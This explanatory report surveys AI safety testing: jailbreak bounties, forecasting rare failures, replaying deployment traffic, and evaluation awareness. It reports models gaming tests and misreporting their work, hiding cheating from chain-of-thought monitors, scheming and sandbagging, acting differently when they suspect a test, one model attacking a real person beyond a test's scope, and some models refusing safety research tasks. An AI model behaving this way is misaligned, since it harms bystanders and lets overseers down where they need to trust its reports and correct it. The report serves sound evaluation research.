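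However, the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical to release. One report also seemed to succeed at first, because a deployment error let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. The researchers did not count this report, which is reasonable in a test of the classifiers, but a real attacker could also have exploited the error.

In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public demo with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that no participant got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case.

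| | Invited bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, plus 1 borderline |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

Demo participants had an easier task than real attackers in some ways. An automated grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally have responded to the attacks it saw.

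Later programs have been less open. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced in May 2025 that the program would become invite-only. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), which describes the next version of the classifiers, credits testers supported by the bounty company HackerOne, as well as AISI, its US counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* opened to vetted applicants in April 2026, offering $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer five biology questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made it an ongoing private program and doubled the reward, without announcing any results.

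### What zero breaks in 3,000 hours can rule out

Anthropic usually describes the first bounty as more than 3,000 hours of testing, which is near the bottom of its estimated range. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, zero successes in 3,000 hours puts the upper limit on that rate at 3/3,000, or one per 1,000 hours. The central estimate of 4,720 hours lowers the limit to about one per 1,600 hours.

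The public demo illustrates how weak this evidence is. Testers there found one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, they would still find none in 3,000 hours 44% of the time. The two contests used different questions and conditions, so their true rates may well differ, but the results alone do not show that they do.

The limit applies only to attackers like the testers. Suppose people with exceptional skill contributed 1% of the 3,000 hours, or 30 hours in total. The upper limit on their rate would then be one jailbreak per 10 hours. If nobody that skilled took part, the test gives no limit for them.

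Hours from the same person aren't independent either. Someone who hasn't had the right idea after 20 hours may not have it after 200. If success depends mainly on who is trying, it makes more sense to count people than hours. Zero successes among 183 people is compatible with up to 1.6% of similar people succeeding, or 160 out of 10,000. In the public demo, 0.3% of participants found a clear universal jailbreak and 1.2% got answers to every question.

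### Who is missing from the sample

Anthropic had good reasons to screen applicants for ethical judgment, but the screening was meant to exclude the people the safeguards are supposed to stop. This matters mainly because some malicious attackers may be more skilled than the participants, particularly those who work for governments or organized criminals. These attackers also have little reason to reveal a working method for $15,000.

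Other people may enter, find a jailbreak and not report it. A participant who cares only about personal gain will report a jailbreak if the reward is worth more than keeping it secret. A jailbreak that works reliably on many dangerous requests is worth more to its owner than one that barely passes the test, but both earn at most $15,000. Such a participant is therefore most likely to withhold the most powerful jailbreaks. There is no direct evidence of how often this happens. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants earned the reward for answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's, and might have found stronger attacks with more incentive.

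A jailbreak reported to a company can also be missing from public counts. OpenAI's bounty requires participants to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers and findings. This secrecy keeps dangerous methods from spreading, but outsiders must rely on the results the company chooses to publish. Anthropic also accepts reports of universal jailbreaks that people find on social media and public forums, but these reports don't cover methods that are kept secret.

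Even the count of participants depends on detection. Anthropic counted people as active only if they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times, so anyone the classifiers never blocked would not count as active. This probably made little difference, since such a person could still have claimed the reward.

Many of the attackers missing from these contests are surely less skilled than the testers. Anthropic told participants how the system was built and, for most of the program, let them resubmit after learning which answers had passed. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. The contests therefore probably overstate what a typical attacker can do and understate what the best can do. The best attackers matter out of proportion to their number, because other people can reuse a method once it leaks.

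### Successes that are worth little

Jailbreak tests can also overcount successes. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that earlier scoring methods significantly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, compared with human judgments. Many answers that counted as successes contained little useful information, partly because jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training tended to make the model less capable.

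Bad scoring can still change a result greatly. In the 2026 experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when a grader looked for specific and convincing answers. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 only repeated the request. Taking the best of many answers makes this problem worse. A grader that wrongly passes 1% of harmless answers will pass at least one in a batch of 100 harmless answers about 63% of the time.

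Graders can also err in the other direction. A third method, a trained classifier, found no successes for an attack that the specificity grader scored at 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues note that telling which was right would require independent labels.

A specific and convincing answer may still be wrong. Researchers cannot easily check instructions for building a bomb, so *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as math and biology. The researchers trained models to refuse these questions, then jailbroke the models and graded their answers. Across eight jailbreaks and five benchmarks, they found a consistent loss of accuracy, which they call the jailbreak tax. On math, every jailbreak got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

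The jailbreak tax is less reassuring if skilled attackers can largely avoid it. AISI reports that its experts' universal jailbreaks extract information almost as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards. It also cautions that a model's compliance does not show whether a novice could use the answer. These findings suggest that tests overcount successes most when both the attacks and the scoring are crude, and that skilled attackers, whom the tests underrepresent, lose less accuracy. Published success rates may therefore be too high for jailbreaks in general but too low for the dangerous ones.

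Counting only universal jailbreaks may also hide some successful attacks. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic's bounty set this goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Anthropic reasons that making a weapon takes many steps, and that a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly all of them. In an illustrative model, Sharma and colleagues give an attacker a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful participant. The attacker would then have a 0.6% chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps. But the model treats the steps as independent, and an attacker may already know how to do most of them. An expert who is stuck on one step needs only one good answer, and that attack would count as a failure in a contest for universal jailbreaks.

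## Can tests before release find behavior too rare to appear in them?

A test can miss a behavior because the behavior is rare, even if the model doesn't try to hide it and any grader would recognize it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that is likely to comply with a forbidden request for only one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts has about a 1% chance of including such a prompt. A deployment that receives ten billion prompts will include about a hundred.

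Random sampling gives the correct rate of a rare behavior on average over many tests, but a single test will probably record no cases if the behavior is rare enough. If a behavior occurs once in ten million conversations, about 90% of million-conversation tests will record no cases, and most of the others will record one, which is ten times the true rate. By the rule of three, a developer who finds no cases in one such test can rule out only rates above about 30 in ten million. If the most severe kinds of misbehavior are also the rarest, most tests will miss them for this reason alone.

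A behavior can be rare because few prompts trigger it, or because the prompts that can trigger it seldom do. Testers who collect only one answer per prompt will often miss the second kind. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models without jailbreaks. Llama 3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Some of the increase could be grader error, since each additional answer is another chance to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one.

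### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a model's answer to it shows a particular behavior. Two queries with elicitation probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million will both look safe in an ordinary test, but the model is 10,000 times more likely to fail on the first. Estimating these probabilities can therefore show how close a model came to failing, even when the test contains no failures.

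The method starts with m test queries of the kind that the model will receive after release. The researchers estimate the elicitation probability p of each query and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The researchers take the ten highest scores in the test, estimate S at each from its rank, and fit a straight line:

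log S(ψ) = aψ + b

In a deployment with n queries, the highest score should be near the level that one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives this level as −(log n + b)/a. Converting this score back to a probability gives the forecast for the riskiest of the n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of the largest value in a big sample approaches one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, for which the plot of log S against the score is nearly a straight line at high scores. Each tenfold increase in queries then divides the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same number. The table shows an invented example where that number is 2.

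| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 (10⁻²) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 (10⁻¹) | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 3 (10⁻⁰·⁵) | Forecast |

In this case, a test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly find no failures. But a million queries would probably include at least one that makes the model misbehave in about a third of its answers to that query.

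### How far the forecasts reached

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. The researchers tested 100 to 1,000 of these queries and used the results to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4. However, 72% of the main method's forecasts were within a factor of 10. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The main method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because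 they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which can be tiny even if the model often gives the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term in each one. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. In cases where every query in the test had an elicitation probability below 50% but at least one in the larger set was above 50%, the method correctly predicted that the larger set would exceed 50% three-quarters of the time.

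The larger sets were at most about a thousand times bigger than the tests, so the researchers could have tested every query in them directly. They expect the method to work for billions of queries but have not checked. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real users may change what they ask once they learn what a new model can do.

Schwarzer and Niekum later tried the method on real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They used prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's response began with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true maximum was 5 to 246 times the forecast. This was a harsh test because each forecast used only 44 prompts, less than half the number in Jones and colleagues'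 smallest test. With 5,000 prompts and other measures, such as response length, the forecasts were more often too high.

Forecasts can be too low because a rare kind of query may be missing from the test. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual and very effective attack. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment with 100,000 queries will contain about ten. The ten highest test scores then describe only ordinary queries, and the line fitted to them would pass near the unusual ones only by chance. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a better forecasting formula cannot fix this if the model's behavior on common queries reveals little about its behavior on rare ones. They instead train the model so that its highest scores follow a more predictable pattern. This made forecasts more accurate in small models, but they warn that training against a risk score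 can make the score a worse measure of safety.

### Making rare answers more common

Estimating elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer to correct for the change. If an answer is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original, it counts as one-thousandth of a case. On average, the weighted count gives the original model's rate. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

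This removes the need to choose a fixed sentence in advance, but it requires access to the model's internals and still depends on a grader to recognize harm. The estimates also varied greatly with wording. For one request, a plain rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, from about 1 in a million to 19%. A test that uses only one wording of each request can therefore misjudge the risk by several orders of magnitude.

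Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst case on unseen queries, but the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and the random split probably put rewordings of the same requests in both sets. Their result is better evidence for the probability estimates than for extrapolation to a much larger deployment.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) approach a rare event in stages, without access to the model's internals. For example, they find the most extreme tenth of responses, search near the prompts that produced them, and then repeat the process. Three such stages reach an event with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. They measured overlong and repetitive answers to artificial prompts, and they caution that the resulting probabilities are not estimates of how often users would encounter the behavior.

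### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's method, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tests a candidate model on user messages sampled at random from recent ChatGPT traffic. The model receives each conversation up to and including the sampled message, then writes the next response. An automated audit searches the responses for new kinds of misbehavior, and language-model graders count the known kinds. These counts are used to forecast rates after release, when the same graders measure the actual rates in real traffic.

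The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, including hateful content, made-up facts and lies about using tools. The main sample left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. A larger sample with the same exclusions would still miss misbehavior concentrated there.

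The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20. None of them inspected the outcomes until the next day. The forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Category | Previous model's rate | Simulation forecast | Actual rate |
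|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very good. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This occurred 21 times as often as forecast. The forecast also implied a large fall from the previous model's rate, but the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software environments. They estimate that a perfect simulated environment would have kept the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

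Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some categories are always much more common than others, so even a simple forecast can produce a high correlation. For the 20 GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation was about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates. The registered statistical test also found no overall advantage for the simulation over that simple forecast. The simulation did better on 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these categories, but they can't tell in advance which ones they will be.

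### The floor on what a simulation can find

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest rate its method can detect at about 1 in 200,000 messages. The researchers sampled roughly 200,000 conversations from each of the earlier releases. A behavior at that rate would appear once in such a sample on average, and 37% of samples would not contain it. It could still occur 5,000 times in a billion messages.

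The lowest rate that tests can rule out is higher for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has defined yet. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit will find any new kind that appears at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, and allowing for up to ten unknown kinds, they calculate that they can rule out only new kinds that occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. Their audit of earlier simulated data would have caught calculator hacking before it first appeared in GPT-5.1. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behavior, and they tested the audit with hindsight.

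A larger sample can reveal rarer behavior, but it may have to be very large. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in ten million conversations, OpenAI would have to simulate about 30 million. Williams and colleagues suggest simulating risky conversations more often and then adjusting the estimate to correct for this, as in importance sampling. Neither approach would find behavior that depends on a tool or ability that no previous conversation involved.

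### Does the model notice?

Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for a model to recognize, which matters if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behavior as real use or a test. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but 99% to 100% of records from each group of conventional tests. GPT-5.2 also reasoned about how it was being overseen in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, but in 62% of tests for scheming.

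Agents' work is harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that change. For about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the researchers used another language model to imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They then asked a model to pick the real record from a pair in which the other was simulated. At first, it chose the simulated record only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers supplied more context, including the original code, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

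These results show that the simulation offers few obvious clues, but not that the model behaves as it would in real use. The calculator-hacking forecast came from the same kind of simulated chat and was still off by a factor of 21.

### Can outsiders do the same?

Only OpenAI can replay its private traffic, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) replayed about 100,000 public WildChat conversations instead. These date from 2023 and 2024, and many are very short. Even so, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

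The public data worked much less well for misbehavior associated with agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large in those categories as in the others. The public sample is also smaller, so a behavior must occur at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing even once. Outside researchers can therefore check ordinary chatbot failures fairly well, but they have much weaker evidence about agents and rare behavior.

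### Why hard cases can mislead

Because ordinary conversations contain few failures, testers often focus on prompts that are likely to cause them. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, include results on "challenging prompts," real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared how well these prompts and the simulation predicted whether a category of disallowed content would become more or less common. Among categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 of 13 (54%).

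Some details make the gap less dramatic. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right while the challenging prompts got two. Three of the challenging prompts' six errors were for extremism, where every model scored zero and the researchers counted the tie as wrong. When the researchers included categories that had barely changed, the simulation got 20 of 27 right and the challenging prompts got 16.

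Challenging prompts still poorly predicted real rates. When the prompts were about non-violent wrongdoing, failures fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to zero for GPT-5.4. Extrapolating from earlier models' results predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 real responses. The actual rate was 11.4, barely below the previous model's and close to the simulation's forecast of 12.0. A developer can fix the failures it has collected without fixing those that other prompts cause. The collection may also overrepresent situations that users rarely create.

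Testing only hard cases can therefore show that a rare failure is possible, but not how often it will happen. A random sample gives realistic proportions but leaves out the rarest behavior. OpenAI continues to use both, and recommends adversarial testing for severe failures too rare to appear in the simulation.

Even a test designed for severe behavior may mostly measure common failures. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models by how often they misbehaved in ordinary chats from WildChat. The order was almost the same as in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates scenarios to provoke high-stakes misbehavior. They suggest that ordinary chats may reveal something about severe risks, or that common problems such as made-up facts may largely determine Petri's overall scores, but they do not know which is right.

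### When the forecast and the outcome share an error

OpenAI checks its forecasts by applying the same graders before and after release. This makes the comparison fair, but the check tests only whether the simulation predicts what the graders will flag. If the graders miss a kind of misbehavior in the simulation, they will probably miss it in real traffic too.

Suppose a model misbehaves openly 80 times and evasively 20 times in every 100,000 responses. If the graders catch 90% of the open cases and 5% of the evasive ones, they will report a rate of 73. Now suppose the next model misbehaves evasively 200 times instead of 20. A perfect simulation will forecast a reported rate of 82, and the graders will find 82 after release. The forecast will show no error, even though the true rate has risen from 100 to 280.

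False positives cause a similar problem. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 will flag about 10 per 100,000 even if the behavior never happens. Five of the 20 GPT-5.4 categories had a reported rate below 10 per 100,000. A forecast that closely matched the outcome would not show that such a rate was real.

Changing the grader helps only if the new one makes different mistakes. Sheahan and Carroll used GPT-5.4 to judge 15 models from four companies and acknowledged that this grader might favor OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and may have the same weaknesses.

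Williams and colleagues validated their graders before using them, and they say the published rates come from a measurement procedure that may be imperfect. For categories such as fabricated facts, the graders rely on a model's chain of thought to tell whether it knew it was misleading the user. If that knowledge stopped appearing in later models' reasoning, the forecast and the measured rate would both fall.

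## When detected misbehavior falls, has misbehavior fallen?

The rate of misbehavior that a test records is the true rate in the test multiplied by the detector's recall, so the recorded rate can fall because the model behaves better or because the detector catches a smaller share of the misbehavior. The model may also have learned to recognize tests. It may then behave better in tests but not elsewhere, in which case the test result is correct but is weak evidence about ordinary use.

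Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits the term to Needham and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that leading models can distinguish records of tests from records that resemble real use. One outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

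### A fall from 13% to 0.4%

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for scheming, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consider written rules against deception before acting. They measured how often the models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The 26 evaluations differed from the training tasks and contained more than 180 environments. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

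o3's recorded rate fell by a factor of about 32. The table shows four ways this could have happened, assuming that recall was 90% before the training and that o3 originally behaved the same in tests as in ordinary use. Only the recorded rates come from the study.

| Explanation | Recall after training | Covert actions in tests, relative to ordinary use | True rate in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
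| Better conduct only | 90% | 100% | 14.4% → 0.44% |
| Lower recall only | 2.8% | 100% | 14.4% → 14.4% |
| Test recognition only | 90% | 3.1% | 14.4% → 14.4% |
| A mixture | 45% | 50% | 14.4% → 1.8% |

If conduct had not improved, either recall would have to collapse or the model would have to suppress 97% of its covert actions during tests. Either is possible, but a mixture seems more likely. In the mixture shown, the true rate falls by a factor of eight, which would still be a large improvement.

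After training, the models' chains of thought more often mentioned being evaluated, so the researchers had reason to suspect that the models recognized the tests. They altered the reasoning to express more or less awareness of a test and measured covert actions again. The more awareness the reasoning expressed, the fewer covert actions the models took. The researchers concluded that awareness could have caused part of the fall in covert actions. The experiment covers only awareness that a model writes down, and a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

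### Do models behave better when watched?

A July 2026 replication of Apollo's earlier scheming tests, posted on the forum LessWrong, found almost no such effect. Each agent worked in a sandbox for up to 20 turns after reading a memo that described the situation as either an evaluation or real use. In almost every variation, the scheming rates under the two memos differed by no more than a couple of percentage points. The largest remaining difference, 27 points for Claude Opus, came from a comparison with five runs per condition and was neither statistically significant nor reproducible. A colleague who varied the oversight and the strength of the agents' goals on three other models also found no effect.

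Under the memo that announced monitoring, models wrote that they might be under evaluation in 60% to 87% of runs, yet they behaved about the same. This is good evidence against a large effect in these models and scenarios. It is weaker evidence about what they would do if they were sure nobody was watching, because a memo announcing real use may not convince a model that already suspects a test.

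The replication also shows how a faulty detector can create or hide a change. OpenAI's o1 at first appeared to scheme 40 points more often when it believed it was unobserved. However, the scoring program had counted an empty output file as a violation before the model had done anything, and 676 of the 712 affected runs were false positives. The difference disappeared when the researchers fixed the program. A comparison of results from before and after the fix would have shown a large improvement even though the model had not changed.

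Another detector looked only for covert actions. In a scenario where developers were about to deploy a harmful AI system, it recorded covert action by Claude Opus in 12% of runs. In the other 88%, Opus objected openly. The detector counted covert actions correctly, but its counts could not distinguish a model that objected openly from one that did nothing.

Measures of awareness can mislead in the same way. The share of runs in which models wrote about a possible evaluation fell to between 0% and 40% when the memo was more ordinary and did not mention monitoring, though each model had only ten runs. An awareness rate therefore means little without a description of the test. When OpenAI replayed conversations to forecast behavior, for example, reasoning about a possible evaluation was about as rare as in real traffic.

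The finding of no effect may already be out of date. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat. The line stated that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it, while Claude Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the results tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

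Fable 5.2 also cheated in about 10% of runs on a wider benchmark of such tasks, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But when peralice tried Fable 5.2 on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, it cheated, and it seemed to lie and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. The threefold drop in cheating may therefore apply mainly to tasks that look like traps.

Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness in its models' internal states as well as in what they write. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that investigators with tools for reading internal states linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema found little or no estimate from Anthropic of how much this awareness changes the models' behavior,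 or in which direction.

Suppose a model never misbehaves in the 43% of audits where awareness of being tested affects its choices. If it would otherwise misbehave equally often in every audit, the recorded rate is 57% of the rate without awareness, and correcting for this means multiplying the recorded rate by about 1.75. The correction could be much larger if the scenarios where the model would otherwise misbehave most often are also the easiest to recognize as tests.

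### From 60% to zero in newer models

AISI faced this problem after Mythos 5 attacked a real person outside the scope of a cybersecurity test in July 2026. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see whether other models would do the same (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone unconnected with its task. In cases where a model did not try, they analyzed why it stopped.

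| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
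| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The rates for the Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 are between 0% and 1%. These models also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say with confidence whether the newer models were better aligned or better at recognizing the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

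When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the test was for, 45% of its answers mentioned alignment. The question may have prompted some of these answers, but the gap between 45% and the 2% rate of spontaneous remarks suggests that counting only spontaneous remarks can miss a lot of awareness.

A low rate can also reflect a lack of ability. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because it met or expected practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have continued, and OpenAI's next two models in the table did attempt deliveries. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for its working text, so its 8% rate might have been higher in longer runs.

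Recognizing a simulation can raise the recorded rate too. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. If it attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt, the 32% overstates how often it would attack real people. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested has a reason to behave well, while one that only thinks its surroundings are fake may ignore the consequences. Counting both as "awareness" in a single rate can hide these opposite effects.

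### Training against a monitor

In these examples, the model's behavior during the test is in doubt. Detected misbehavior can also fall because the detector misses more of it, particularly if developers use its verdicts in training. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave the first clear demonstration of this with a reasoning model in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025).

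In one study, a model learning to solve coding tasks sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without doing the work. It often stated this plan in its chain of thought. A monitor model that read this reasoning caught 95% of two common kinds of cheating, while one that saw only the actions caught 60%. The researchers then penalized the model during training whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. After enough training, the model still cheated often but no longer revealed its intent, so the monitor missed the cheating.

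Someone who saw only the monitor's flags would have concluded that the training had worked. Baker and colleagues knew that the model was still cheating because the cheating showed in its code. When misbehavior leaves no such evidence, a developer could not tell whether fewer flags meant less misbehavior. Light training did reduce some cheating, so the experiment does not show that all training against a monitor ends this way.

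Developers have still exposed models' reasoning to graders. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz lists this among the problems the company disclosed and says it happened "quite a lot." Such exposure can teach models to hide their reasoning, but it does not establish that these models learned to do so.

A chain of thought can also be uninformative when the model doesn't appear to be hiding anything. When Järviniemi and colleagues had several models continue a simulated version of the July attack, the models that attacked considered harm to real people or systems explicitly in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its target was simulated. Anthropic found similar reasoning in one of its own incidents and concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged the behavior,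 because the reasoning appeared to justify it. A monitor that looks for stated bad intentions would catch few such cases, even if nobody had trained the model against that monitor.

### A test that found no sabotage

A result of zero detected misbehavior raises the same questions as a fall. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models from 2025 would sabotage AI safety research: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company. Its tasks included writing training data and choosing monitors, often to change a model's behavior in ways the assistant might oppose. In some scenarios, the model to be changed was the assistant itself.

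A language-model grader flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. The researchers read a subset of the flagged runs and judged every run they read to be a false positive, mostly because the model had given a reasonable justification for suboptimal work. They reported no confirmed sabotage and found it hard to tune the grader without a confirmed case. Reading flagged runs also does not show how much sabotage the grader missed.

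A model's explanation can also mislead a human reader. When peralice first skimmed the runs in which a grader had accused Fable 5.2 of cheating, the accusations seemed to be false positives. On a closer look, peralice found that Fable 5.2 had described its solutions using numbers that differed from those in its code. Nothing suggests that this happened in AISI's test, but it is a reason to check a model's work before accepting its description of that work.

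Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, usually because they objected to the purpose of the research. An open refusal is not sabotage, but refusals complicated the result because a model can't sabotage a task it refuses. Suppose a model refused half of 1,000 independent tasks and a perfect grader found no sabotage in the rest. That would exclude sabotage rates above about 0.6%, compared with about 0.3% if the model had attempted all 1,000.

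Souly, Kirk and colleagues counted refusals separately and tried to get past them. The tester, a language model, could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. When the assistant was working without a user, the tester sent at least five automatic notices telling it to continue before starting again. Some models then did the task, which gave them more chances to commit sabotage, though a model that gives in after repeated notices may behave differently from one that agrees at once.

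To make the test harder to recognize, the researchers imitated the software around Claude Code. They asked models to compare records of simulated coding work with records of AISI's own use. On ordinary tasks, the best model picked out the simulation 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The sabotage scenarios remained easier to spot because the tasks themselves were unusually sensitive. Without extended reasoning, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 26.5%. With extended reasoning, the rates rose to 17.1% and 36.3%. The rate for GPT-5 was zero, but the researchers could not read its reasoning.

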